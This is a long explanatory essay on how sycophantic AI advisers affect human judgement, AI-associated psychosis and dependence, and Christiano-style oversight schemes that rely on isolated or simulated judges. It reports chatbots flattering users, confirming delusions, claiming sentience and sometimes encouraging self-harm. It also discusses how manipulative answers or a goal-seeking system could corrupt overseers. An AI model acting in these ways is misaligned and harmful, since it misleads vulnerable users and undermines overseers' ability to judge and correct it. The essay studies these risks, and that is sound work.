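Overseers' questions rarely have answers as clear as a number puzzle's. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied personal disputes, in which it is harder to say who is right. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The comparison included 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

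Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they thought they were in the right, and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

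| Experiment | Feeling in the right, endorsed compared with criticised | Willingness to repair, endorsed compared with criticised |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing ones. The tone of the replies did not affect how much they changed people's judgement. People trusted a reply less if they thought it came from AI, but it influenced them just as much.

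There was no neutral group, so these figures measure the gap between endorsement and criticism, and criticism may account for part of it. The researchers had found that people often took neutral replies as agreement, which makes an impartial adviser harder to design. The evidence on dependence is weaker. People who received endorsement said they were about 13% more likely to come back with similar questions, but they were stating an intention after a single exchange.

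The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. If advice on releases has the same gap, it would leave out the point of view of the people whose data might leak.

Sycophantic chatbots seem to change people's political views more through one-sided facts than through flattery. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on gun control, abortion, immigration and healthcare. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, and raised their opinion of their own intelligence and empathy. Chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect on their views. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the third experiment, which compared chatbots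 that supplied facts with chatbots that only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts drove the change in views, while validation mostly made the conversation more enjoyable.

People in these experiments considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. This makes sycophancy hard to correct through user feedback, because users would report the challenging chatbots instead. However, a chatbot that always disagrees gives users no better evidence of whether they are right than one that always agrees.

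Not every experiment finds that sycophancy affects confidence. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared opinion discussions with an objective chatbot, an ordinary one and two sycophantic ones. People's confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between chatbots. Perhaps discussing an opinion makes people surer of it, whatever replies they get. People still rated the objective chatbot lower for respect than the most sycophantic one (3.66 versus 4.47).

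### Learning a machine's bias

Training an AI on people's answers can also reinforce the beliefs behind them, even if no adviser ever agrees with anyone. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked 50 people whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition system trained on their answers said "sad" 65% of the time. Another 50 people then judged faces and saw this system's answer after each of their own. By the end, they answered "sad" 61% of the time before seeing the system's answer.

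When people saw other people's answers instead, they did not become more biased. The difference arose partly because the AI system's answers were more biased than people's, and partly due to whether the answers were labelled as coming from an AI system or a person. People changed their minds in 33% of disagreements with the AI system but only 11% of disagreements with another person.

The system exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When it was trained on correct labels with a 3% bias added, it reproduced the 3% bias, but when it was trained on random labels with the same bias, it answered "sad" every time. A similar problem could arise when a company trains an AI adviser on past approvals. If reviewers disagreed a lot about difficult cases but leaned slightly towards release, the adviser could learn to favour release much more strongly than any of them did.

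The same mechanism can also improve people's judgement. In another experiment, people estimated how many moving dots were going to the right, and working with an accurate algorithm made their own estimates more accurate. A biased algorithm had an equally large effect in the wrong direction, but people believed it had influenced them less than the accurate one. Both tasks are very different from judging a test report, and the systems were not chatbots.

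### Real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026), a study led by Anthropic, looked for similar patterns in actual use. Claude models classified 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. For each conversation, they rated three ways it could disempower the user as absent, mild, moderate or severe.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe example | Share rated severe | Share with signs that it happened |
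|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user relies on the AI for moral verdicts | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

Severe distortion of reality was possible in about one conversation in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any type made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

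The conversations that could distort beliefs looked a lot like the loop in the formal models. Sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism, and outright fabrication was rare. Users typically asked for confirmation, got it and built on it. In most groups of such conversations, the distortion grew as the exchange went on. Users who asked for moral verdicts also kept asking, but usually about the same situation and without the distortion growing.

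Users also gave a thumbs-up to conversations flagged as moderate or severe more often than to conversations in general. In the feedback data, flagged conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but a change in who submits feedback could explain it.

Most of these figures measure the potential for harm. The researchers could detect actual harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, for example by regretting a message the AI had written. They found no distorted value judgements this way, but that is weak evidence that there were none, because a person whose values have shifted may never notice. The classifier's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but one level on the four-level scale can separate moderate from severe. The low rate for software is mildly reassuring for overseers,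 although deciding how much risk to accept in a release is not purely technical.

### When AI talks people out of false beliefs

Conversations with AI can also weaken false beliefs, including strongly held ones. In studies published in 2024, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI that argued against it using evidence chosen for each person. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that belief fell by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, which is unusually large for this kind of research. It also reports that the method still worked when people knew the AI was trying to persuade them, and when a single tailored message replaced the conversation. Larger changes were associated with factual argument, not with rapport or storytelling.

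*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) extends this to recent events, for which the AI had little published evidence to use. Conversations of about seven minutes reduced both belief in the theories and suspicion of a cover-up, and some of the effect persisted.

So AI does not inevitably reinforce what people think. But these systems were instructed to argue against the user's belief, which is the opposite of sycophancy. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes experiments in which people named a theory they were unsure about, then talked to an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could increase people's belief in the theory as well as reduce it.

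These results fit with those of Rathje and colleagues. In both cases, most of the effect came from the facts the AI supplied, and the selection of facts determined whether people ended up closer to the truth.

### Asking for confirmation of a release

Suppose the reviewer writes to the adviser, "I think the leak was a test fault, so we're fine to release on Friday. Can you confirm?" The adviser now knows which answer the reviewer hopes for before it says anything about the evidence. If it agrees, and the reviewer has already counted three agreements at four to one, counting a fourth the same way raises their confidence from 88% to 97%. If half of the adviser's replies agree automatically, it would take 14 agreements in total, each based on separate evidence, to justify that much confidence.

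The reviewer can roughly check how much to trust the agreement by opening a new conversation and claiming the opposite, that the leak was real. If the adviser agrees with this too, its agreement isn't evidence for either claim. If it gives the same answer as before, that answer deserves more weight, though it could still be wrong.

The timing of the adviser's opinion also matters. Mythos Preview revised its review of the Sonnet 5 assessment after hearing a person's explanation, but a sycophantic model would probably have accepted a poor explanation too. The original criticism was therefore better evidence than the revised review.

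Agreement can also reinforce the beliefs of a reviewer who leans towards refusal. The adviser agrees that the leak looks serious, the reviewer asks what else might be wrong, and after a few exchanges a safe system seems too dangerous to release. That mistake is usually less harmful than a bad release, because more testing can correct it.

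## Delusion, dependence and distress

A reviewer who has become 88% sure that a test was faulty is mistaken but isn't ill. If a colleague uses the log to show that the leak was real, the reviewer will probably accept it. A *delusion* is a false belief that a person keeps despite strong evidence against it. Delusions are a main symptom of *psychosis*, a loss of contact with reality that can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thinking. Psychiatrists and journalists have described people who developed delusions during long exchanges with chatbots. The loop of agreement between chatbot and user may partly explain these cases, but it doesn't explain why so few users become ill.

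### What the label covers

*AI-associated psychosis* means delusions or other psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen in connection with chatbot use. The press usually calls it "AI psychosis". *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, treats the term as a description, not an established diagnosis, and notes that existing reports can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist interviewed in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, prefers the word "associated" for the same reason.

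One Danish case shows why psychiatrists take the possibility seriously. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He started using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis, then asked it for advice on self-development. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them before entering a psychiatric ward. Seven months after discharge, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

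Munkholm and Østergaard conclude that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The case does show that a person with no known history of such illness can become seriously ill while using a chatbot. But mania often first appears in people about the man's age, and nobody can know what would have happened to him without ChatGPT.

### Cause, trigger, amplifier or theme

Several explanations fit his case. ChatGPT may have caused an illness that he would never otherwise have had, or triggered an episode that he was already at risk of. The mania may also have started by itself and led him to use ChatGPT for hours, which then made it worse. Sarma has a patient for whom taking a lot of showers is an early sign of mania, and heavy chatbot use could be one too.

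For some patients, AI may be only a new theme for an existing illness. Delusions have long featured the technology of the day. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1919 account of a patient who believed that an "influencing machine" had invisible wires running to their bed.

These explanations differ on what would happen without chatbots. If chatbots cause psychosis, fewer people would ever become psychotic. If chatbots trigger it, many of the same people would still fall ill, but later. If they amplify it, the same people would have milder or shorter episodes. If AI is only a theme, the delusions would be about something else. A hospital could see growing numbers of AI-related cases under any of these explanations.

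Doctors can sometimes judge which explanation fits a particular patient. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties in Britain. A chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but his doctors attributed the episode mainly to drugs.

Most cases probably have more than one cause. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's vulnerabilities and habits interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. They call this mechanism provisional. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms, acknowledges that little is known about exactly how these delusions arise.

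### What hospital records can show

The largest clinical study is *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026). Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for AI-related keywords and kept only patients with a diagnosis of psychosis. Two raters then read the notes and discarded incidental matches, which left 73 patients.

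The raters judged that chatbot use had worsened psychosis in 28 of the 73 people. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, which fits the idea that AI is a new theme for delusions. The remaining 17 had used chatbots harmlessly, for example to find recipes.

The 28 cases make up 0.013% of the 215,712 patients, or about 1 in 7,700. This is probably an undercount, since a case could appear only if somebody mentioned the chatbot and a clinician wrote it down. If clinicians recorded one case in ten, the true rate would be about 0.13%. The figure also doesn't measure the risk of using a chatbot, because nobody knows how many of the patients used one. Bergson and colleagues describe it as conditional on a diagnosis of psychosis, but this seems wrong, because only the cases had to have that diagnosis.

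Of the 28 patients, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 harmless users and 8 of the 28 who had delusions about AI but no documented use. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that people in the early stages are trying to make sense of strange experiences and are "hungry for answers". Clinicians may also write fuller notes about a first episode, which could explain part of the difference but probably not all of it, because fuller notes should also have recorded more harmless chatbot use.

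The 61% is a share of 28 cases, so it doesn't measure how often first episodes of psychosis involve a chatbot. A first psychotic episode also isn't always a first mental illness. Of these patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication and 16 had previously been in a psychiatric hospital, so at least five had both an earlier hospital stay and a first episode of psychosis.

The researchers also classed the chatbot as an amplifier of existing symptoms in 18 cases, the object of the delusion in 6, and a catalyst for new symptoms in a previously healthy person in 3. One case fitted no category, and none fitted "coauthor", in which patient and chatbot develop a harmful story together over many exchanges. That may be because the raters had only clinicians' notes, which rarely record a conversation in enough detail to show this.

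Twenty-four of the 28 cases dated from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy. The timing suggests that GPT-4o may have contributed, but more people were also using chatbots by then, and more clinicians had heard of the problem.

Clinicians at Vanderbilt began their study because they were seeing more patients with AI-related delusions. However, John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, told Harvard University (2026) that he had expected a wave of such patients after reading the news but had not seen one. Both accounts could be accurate, because Vanderbilt's 28 cases amount to only about one every six weeks across a large medical centre.

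Aarhus University's *New research* describes a similar, earlier search, in which Danish researchers screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They found 38 patients, or 0.07%, whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them. The harms included eating disorders, suicidal thoughts and delusions, with delusions accounting for 11 cases, or 0.02% of all patients screened. Another 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, such as for company or to understand their symptoms.

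Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, calls the cases the tip of the iceberg. He may be right, but we can't tell from the study how many more cases there are, because nobody systematically asked patients about chatbots. He also attributes part of the rise in recorded cases to greater awareness among staff.

### What the companies count

Company figures describe users rather than patients. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The two groups may overlap. Platformer calculated that these rates represented 560,000 and 1.2 million people, based on 800 million weekly users.

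| Source | Count | Out of | Rate | What the rate can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergson and colleagues | Recorded cases of chatbot use worsening psychosis | Mental health patients at one US centre, over about 40 months | 0.013% | A rough minimum for patients there |
| Aarhus University | Recorded cases of possible harm of any kind | Psychiatric patients in one Danish region, over nearly three years | 0.07% | A rough minimum for patients there |
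| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | Users active in one week | 0.07% | How many users may be unwell, whatever the cause |
| OpenAI | Users with possible heightened emotional attachment | Users active in one week | 0.15% | How many users may be too attached |
| Moore and colleagues | Messages with signs of delusional thinking | Users' messages in the chat logs of 19 people | 15.5% | What harmful conversations contain, not how common they are |

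Bergson and colleagues write that their rate converges with OpenAI's, but the two measure different things. OpenAI's figure would include someone who was already psychotic and mentioned it to ChatGPT, even if the replies were helpful. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly 1 in 300 people worldwide, so ChatGPT would have many users with psychosis even if it never made anyone ill.

OpenAI also warns that its system flags some people by mistake. Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 is psychotic or manic in a given week, and that the system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else. It would then flag about 0.07% of users, the same as OpenAI's estimate, but only 13% of those flagged would be psychotic or manic. These error rates are invented, but they show how easily false alarms can make up most of the count when a condition is rare.

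A weekly rate of 0.07% could mean a yearly share anywhere from 0.07%, if the same people are counted every week, to about 3.6%, if different people are counted each week. Anthropic's estimate that about one conversation in 1,300 could severely distort a user's beliefs is a share of conversations rather than people, and a heavy user contributes many conversations.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI that month. Florida had sued in June. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true, and even a ruling against OpenAI would not show how common the harm is.

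### Inside the conversations

Chat logs can contain information that patient records leave out. Moore and colleagues collected logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families did. Many of these people came from a support group, and some had already appeared in the news. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. An AI model labelled the messages for 28 kinds of content, and in a sample its labels matched the researchers' about 78% of the time.

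More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5%, the chatbot gave the user or their ideas grand significance, for instance by describing an idea as the basis of a multibillion-dollar business. Nine of the 19 people developed pseudoscientific theories on topics such as faster-than-light travel, and nine had delusions involving AI sentience. One person began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a fictional character.

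The chatbots responded inconsistently to messages about self-harm and violence. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of these messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10%. One of the 19 people died by suicide. The paper gives two figures, 17% and 33%, for how often chatbots encouraged users who expressed violent thoughts.

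These percentages describe people whom the researchers selected because something had gone wrong. The study had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, so it can't show which features of the conversations made people ill.

Newer models may do better. An updated GPT-5 scored 92% on OpenAI's automated test of difficult mental health conversations, up from 27% for the previous version. However, OpenAI set the standard itself, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time about which replies were good. Psychiatric News reports on an outside study from March 2026 in which every version of ChatGPT tested responded poorly to psychotic prompts at a rate the researchers considered clinically unacceptable.

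### Features that may raise the risk

OpenAI says its safeguards can fall short in long conversations. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk usually builds over days or weeks, so tests of single replies may miss it. In the chat logs, conversations went on for more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest as after other messages. The romantic messages may not have caused this, because people who are strongly attached to a chatbot would probably both say so and keep talking.

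A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may carry a false belief into a new conversation. Some people in the logs did this by hand, pasting in ritual messages they had written to preserve "their" chatbot's personality. Many feared that the company would erase it.

*Secrecy.* Sarma's group at UCSF is developing a questionnaire for problematic chatbot use, which asks whether people are honest with others about what they are doing. *The Parallel Consultation* says that some patients tell their doctors they use a chatbot but not what they discuss with it. A doctor who knows only that a patient uses a chatbot might not realise that it is confirming a delusion.

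Disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people can precede a crisis. But mania reduces sleep, so a person who talks to a chatbot until dawn may already be ill.

*Grandiose or spiritual themes.* Some users report awakenings, soulmates or missions. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, an account of users' AI-fuelled delusions, opens with a woman who went to a beach for a sunset date with a fellow writer who never came. A single extraordinary conversation wouldn't make someone delusional, and many people hold spiritual beliefs without being ill.

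*Attributing a mind to the system.* All 19 people in the logs treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and all but one of the chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience within the next three messages. *You're Not Crazy*, a case report, identifies immersion in a chatbot and "deification" of it as possible warning signs.

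### Emotional dependence

A person can depend on a chatbot without false beliefs about it. The UCSF questionnaire distinguishes functional dependence, where someone can no longer complete tasks without a chatbot, from relational dependence, where they prefer its company to that of family and friends. Sarma does not consider either one necessarily a problem by itself.

*The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Dupré, 2026) describes a review of research on emotional relationships with chatbots. The review links heavy use to addiction-like attachment and worsening symptoms, but also to short-term relief from loneliness. Because of this relief, lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more in the first place, which makes the harm harder to study.

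Repeated reassurance can also feed anxiety. One patient known to Sarma's team worries about her health and asks ChatGPT about the same ache 20 times a day. Each answer is sensible, but nobody is there to notice the repetition, which may strengthen her habit of asking. An anxious reviewer who keeps asking an adviser whether a release is safe could develop the same habit, even if the adviser is right every time.

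### People who work with AI for a living

The most familiar risk to people who test AI systems or label their output is distress from the material itself. Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules, and some spend their days looking at violence and abuse. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by moderators in the United States who said the work had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. Data annotators label text and images that developers use for training. Kenyan annotators who worked through a contractor for OpenAI, labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, have also described lasting distress. The settlement and the workers' accounts do not establish how common such harm is.

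*Red-teamers*, whom companies pay to provoke harmful output, see similar material. They also write the requests, sometimes posing as an abuser or someone in crisis, which may be distressing in a different way from reading. Some overseers do comparable work, reviewing transcripts that include attempts to obtain weapons or plan abuse. Trauma from reading such transcripts differs from a delusion that an agreeable adviser reinforces, but the same job could expose someone to both.

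Technical knowledge doesn't fully protect people from delusions. *You're Not Crazy* describes a 26-year-old woman with no earlier psychosis or mania who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother, a belief that a chatbot encouraged. According to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, she had worked on large language models. She was also short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants, so the chatbot was one of several possible causes. A single case can't show whether technical knowledge reduces the risk.

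Overseers' mental health has hardly been measured. None of the clinical, company or chat-log figures covers people who work with AI separately, so they can't show whether overseers are at higher or lower risk than the public. Overseers may spend far more time with AI than most users. But people in demanding jobs are probably healthier on average than psychiatric patients, and many have colleagues who would notice a change in them. Multiplying the number of overseers by 0.013% or 0.07% would therefore not give a usable estimate of how many are affected.

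A single company would also struggle to measure the risk. If it followed 300 overseers for a year and saw no cases, it could rule out with 95% confidence only rates above about 1% a year. That is nearly 80 times the rate in the Vanderbilt records, so companies would have to pool their data to learn much.

Some findings from patients probably apply to overseers too. An adviser that confirms whatever it is told is a risk to anyone who is becoming ill. Asking overseers whether they have had psychosis before would be a weak way to find those at risk, since 17 of Vanderbilt's 28 patients had never had an episode before.

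The usual warning signs of delusion may be harder to interpret in an overseer, though. Most psychiatrists would worry about someone who was convinced that they had an important secret task and were being watched. But an overseer at a leading AI company may really be helping to decide whether to release a dangerous system, while bound by a confidentiality agreement and using a computer that their employer monitors. A worried colleague would learn more by asking how the overseer is sleeping, what evidence would change their mind, and whether they would let somebody else read their conversation with the AI.

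## Judging in isolation or in a simulation

An overseer who works alone has no colleague to notice when their judgement starts to get worse. Yet several proposals for making AI systems safe depend on a person who judges alone or for a limited time, or on a simulation or prediction of a real person. Isolation keeps manipulators away from the judge. A time limit makes it practical to collect many judgements, and gives the judge less time to change. A simulated judge could, in theory, spend centuries on a question that a real reviewer might have to settle in days.

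Nobody can yet simulate a person well enough to test the most ambitious of these proposals, so the case for and against them rests mostly on argument. Research on isolated people and on group discussion offers some indirect evidence.

### A goal defined by a hypothetical person

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *indirect normativity* for giving an AI system its values indirectly instead of listing them. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of referring to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* writes the idea as a utility function, which gives every possible world *w* a number:

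*U*(*w*) = how good a person would judge *w* to be after an ideal process of reflection

The AI system would then take whichever action has the highest expected *U*. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* explains, developers who can't teach a system the right values may still be able to teach it a good method for reaching them.

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to describe such a method precisely enough for a computer. The first step is to model one person by recording what they see and do and finding the simplest mathematical model that fits the records. The second step is to imagine this modelled person in a safe place with an extremely powerful computer and as much time as they want. They think, run whatever calculations they like, and produce a number, which the AI system tries to make as high as possible.

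Running this simulation could take an impossible amount of computing, but the system only has to estimate the result, much as a lawyer can predict a verdict before the trial. Even a fairly weak system might work out that the person would want it to keep people safe and ask them what they want.

Christiano offered this as the first precise goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously end in disaster if an AI system pursued it without limits, but he did not think it was an adequate solution.

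### Considered judgement

In Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano makes a related proposal that defines the right answer to a question as the one a person would reach with unlimited help from themselves.

The person receives a question, *Q*, and has a few days to answer it. They can reason, write programs, run experiments and talk to a friend. They can also put any other question to an oracle, *J*, which answers immediately. *R*[*J*] is the set of answers the person gives with *J*'s help. Since the person can pass on *J*'s answers or improve on them, *R*[*J*] should be at least as good as *J*.

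Suppose that *J* = *R*[*J*], so that the oracle already answers every question as the person would after a few days of work with the oracle's help. More reflection would then change nothing, and *J* gives the person's *considered judgement*.

Chess shows why this could be powerful. To find out whether White can win from a position, the person lists White's possible moves and asks *J* whether White wins after each one. *J*'s answers come from the same person doing the same thing one move later, and so on until checkmate, which anyone can recognise. No single step is hard, but together they amount to perfect play. The reviewer could likewise start by asking whether the leak was real. That leads to the question of whether the test read the wrong file, which somebody can settle by opening the log.

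Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such *J* exists if *J* may answer at random, but it doesn't guarantee that *J* is any good. If a reviewer always says the opposite of what *J* says, then when *J* says "release" with probability *q*, the reviewer says it with probability 1 − *q*. The two are equal only when *q* is one-half, so this reviewer's considered judgement is a coin toss. If the reviewer always copies *J*, every value of *q* works, and the definition doesn't settle the question. Chess avoids these problems because each question leads to one nearer the end of the game (draws by repetition need extra care), whereas questions about values may lead back to each other.

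To put the idea into practice, Christiano imagines a very good prediction algorithm that learns from a log of questions and the person's answers. The algorithm answers 99% of questions by predicting what the person would say. The person answers the other 1%, and those questions and answers are added to the log. If the predictions are perfect, they are the person's considered judgement.

### Answers that spread

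The worst fixed point Christiano describes is a virus. Suppose an answer *V* is so persuasive or disorienting that anyone who reads it gives *V* as their own answer, whatever the question. If *J* answers every question with *V*, then so does the person who reads its answers, so *J* = *R*[*J*] holds.

Christiano considers this extreme case unlikely, because a person can answer some questions without consulting *J* and would have no reason to answer those with *V*. He takes milder versions more seriously. If the person asks *J* for the best of a vast number of plans, the plan it picks may be persuasive without being right, for the same reason that the most convincing of 1,000 arguments owes its appeal mostly to persuasion error.

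His main defence is to screen answers before reading them. The person first asks *J* whether looking at the answer would lead them into a mistake. A yes-or-no reply leaves little room for manipulation. But whoever worked out that reply also had *J*'s help, and may have read *V* while doing so.

The more widely answers circulate, the better the screening must be. Suppose the people working on 20 other questions read each answer. If screening stops 90% of harmful answers, each one that gets through still leads to two more that get through, and the number keeps doubling. The number shrinks only if screening stops more than 95%.

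Ordinary mistakes are easier to contain. Christiano compares the problem to computing with unreliable parts, where an error-correcting step is useful only if it removes more errors than it adds. He suggests working very slowly, asking whether each step could introduce an error, and repeating checks in different ways. His intuition is that a careful person could remove errors faster than new ones appear.

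The break-even accuracy for overriding an adviser, *c*/(*c* + *f*), is also the limit for repeated checking, which can raise the share of right answers towards that level but not past it. If each round of checking corrects half of all errors and spoils 1% of right answers, repeating it can bring errors down to about 2% but no lower. If people checked as well as those who had money and feedback in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, at least 16% of answers would still be wrong.

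Even this assumes that each round catches a new share of the remaining errors. Christiano's procedure has the same person live through the same few days again and again, so they may miss the same mistake every time. Rephrasing the question would help with some mistakes, but probably not with a false assumption the person has never thought to doubt.

### A judge who is too limited

Christiano himself raises the objection that a four-year-old with an oracle for their own considered judgement would still have nothing sensible to say about political economy and would still play terrible chess. If the procedure fails for a child, a much wiser being might look back and conclude that it had failed for us too.

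Christiano replies that adults may be above a threshold that the child is below, because they know to ask how they should approach a question and have days instead of seconds to use the answer. This seems right for chess, since almost any patient adult could follow the method. He adds that even if there is no threshold, our considered judgement is probably much wiser than our current judgement.

It's harder to know whether anyone is above the threshold for moral questions than for chess. A reviewer who had left out something important wouldn't feel that anything was missing, just as a child wouldn't. The rules of chess also settle who won, but nothing comparable settles how much risk to strangers is acceptable.

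### Judges who suspect a simulation

Christiano first proposed training the predictor on random questions. Almost all random strings of text are meaningless, so an algorithm could predict 99.999% of the answers correctly and still fail on every question that anyone cares about. The person answering would also have reason to distrust any sensible question. If they tossed 100,000 coins to generate a question and the results spelled out a sensible one about scientific method, they should be almost certain of a trick, even if they had previously put the chance of one at one in a trillion. They might then aim their answer at whoever arranged the trick.

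Christiano's solution is to draw the practice questions from the algorithm's forecast of what people will ask it. Practice questions then look like real ones, so the judge learns nothing unusual from receiving one.

That doesn't help a judge who has other reasons for suspicion. Vladimir Slepnev, who writes about decision theory, pointed out that an idealised person might conclude they were probably in a simulation. If a real judge has 999 simulated copies, all with the same memories as the original, each of the 1,000 should put their chance of being real at 1 in 1,000. A judge who believes this might try to please whoever runs the simulation, or stop caring about people who may not exist. But they might also judge more carefully, since in Christiano's 2012 proposal the simulated person's verdict is the one that counts.

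Wei Dai raised a different worry, that simulated judges may favour themselves. If the reviewer's considered values are partly selfish, a simulated reviewer might ask the AI system to keep it running in a comfortable simulation instead of helping the original. It could do this without being mistaken about the facts or its own values.

Christiano later moved away from hypothetical people for reasons like these. In his newer proposal, an AI system protects real people while they deliberate, and its goal depends on what they actually conclude. The system still has to reason about possible futures, but the people in those futures should be so similar to real people that nobody has grounds to think they exist only to set the system's goals. These people mostly judge how they want their own lives to go.

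The system must not be able to win by corrupting these people. Christiano therefore suggests asking them at short intervals how much of what they value was lost when they became who they are now, and multiplying the shares that survive. If the system replaced someone with an obedient copy, one share would be close to zero, and so would the product. But small losses also accumulate. Losing 0.01% every hour leaves only about 42% after a year, though few people would notice the loss in any single hour. Christiano says this way of combining the scores has many problems.

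A version of Dai's worry also applies here. Someone in a possible future may realise that things went wrong early on, but reporting it could lead the system to choose a different future, in which they never exist. Christiano acknowledges that it isn't clear how to handle this.

### Small pieces or the whole problem

Another way to protect judges is to limit what they see. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders distinguishes two kinds of overseer in Christiano's plan for splitting hard tasks among many assistants. A *high-bandwidth* overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, and can look at as much of the problem as time allows. A *low-bandwidth* overseer sees only tiny pieces of the problem and can pass other material along without looking at it.

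The pieces are tiny. Christiano guessed that an overseer would probably be safe if there were 10⁸ possible inputs, and probably unsafe if there were 10³⁰. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 10⁸ inputs is enough to cover every two-word phrase, and 10³⁰ is enough for every phrase of about seven words. For pictures with 16 shades of grey, the equivalent sizes are about 6 and 24 pixels.

With so few possible inputs, people can check them all in advance. At one minute each, 1,000 people working full-time could check 10⁸ inputs in about ten months, and then know that none of them confuses or corrupts the overseer. Nobody could do this for sixty-page reports. Checking inputs in advance matters more as the number of overseers grows, because a misled overseer can mislead others. If each of 1,000 overseers has a 0.1% chance of reading something that corrupts them, there is a 63% chance that at least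 one will.

The restriction makes people understand less of what they are judging. People use a lot of knowledge that they can't put into words, and they can apply much of it only when they see the whole. A translator who sees only a few words at a time translates worse. Each of the reviewer's colleagues might see one test that failed and then passed on a second try, and find this acceptable. Only someone reading the full log would notice that an engineer had lowered the pass mark before every second try.

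Christiano thinks explicit reasoning can make up for some of this. He describes a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows. One says it's a cat because it has pointed ears, then supports this with simpler claims about lines and angles, until the judge need only check a single pixel. After three rounds, Christiano thought the honest debater could win quite easily. But a cat's ears are much easier to break down into pixels than a moral judgement is into two-word phrases.

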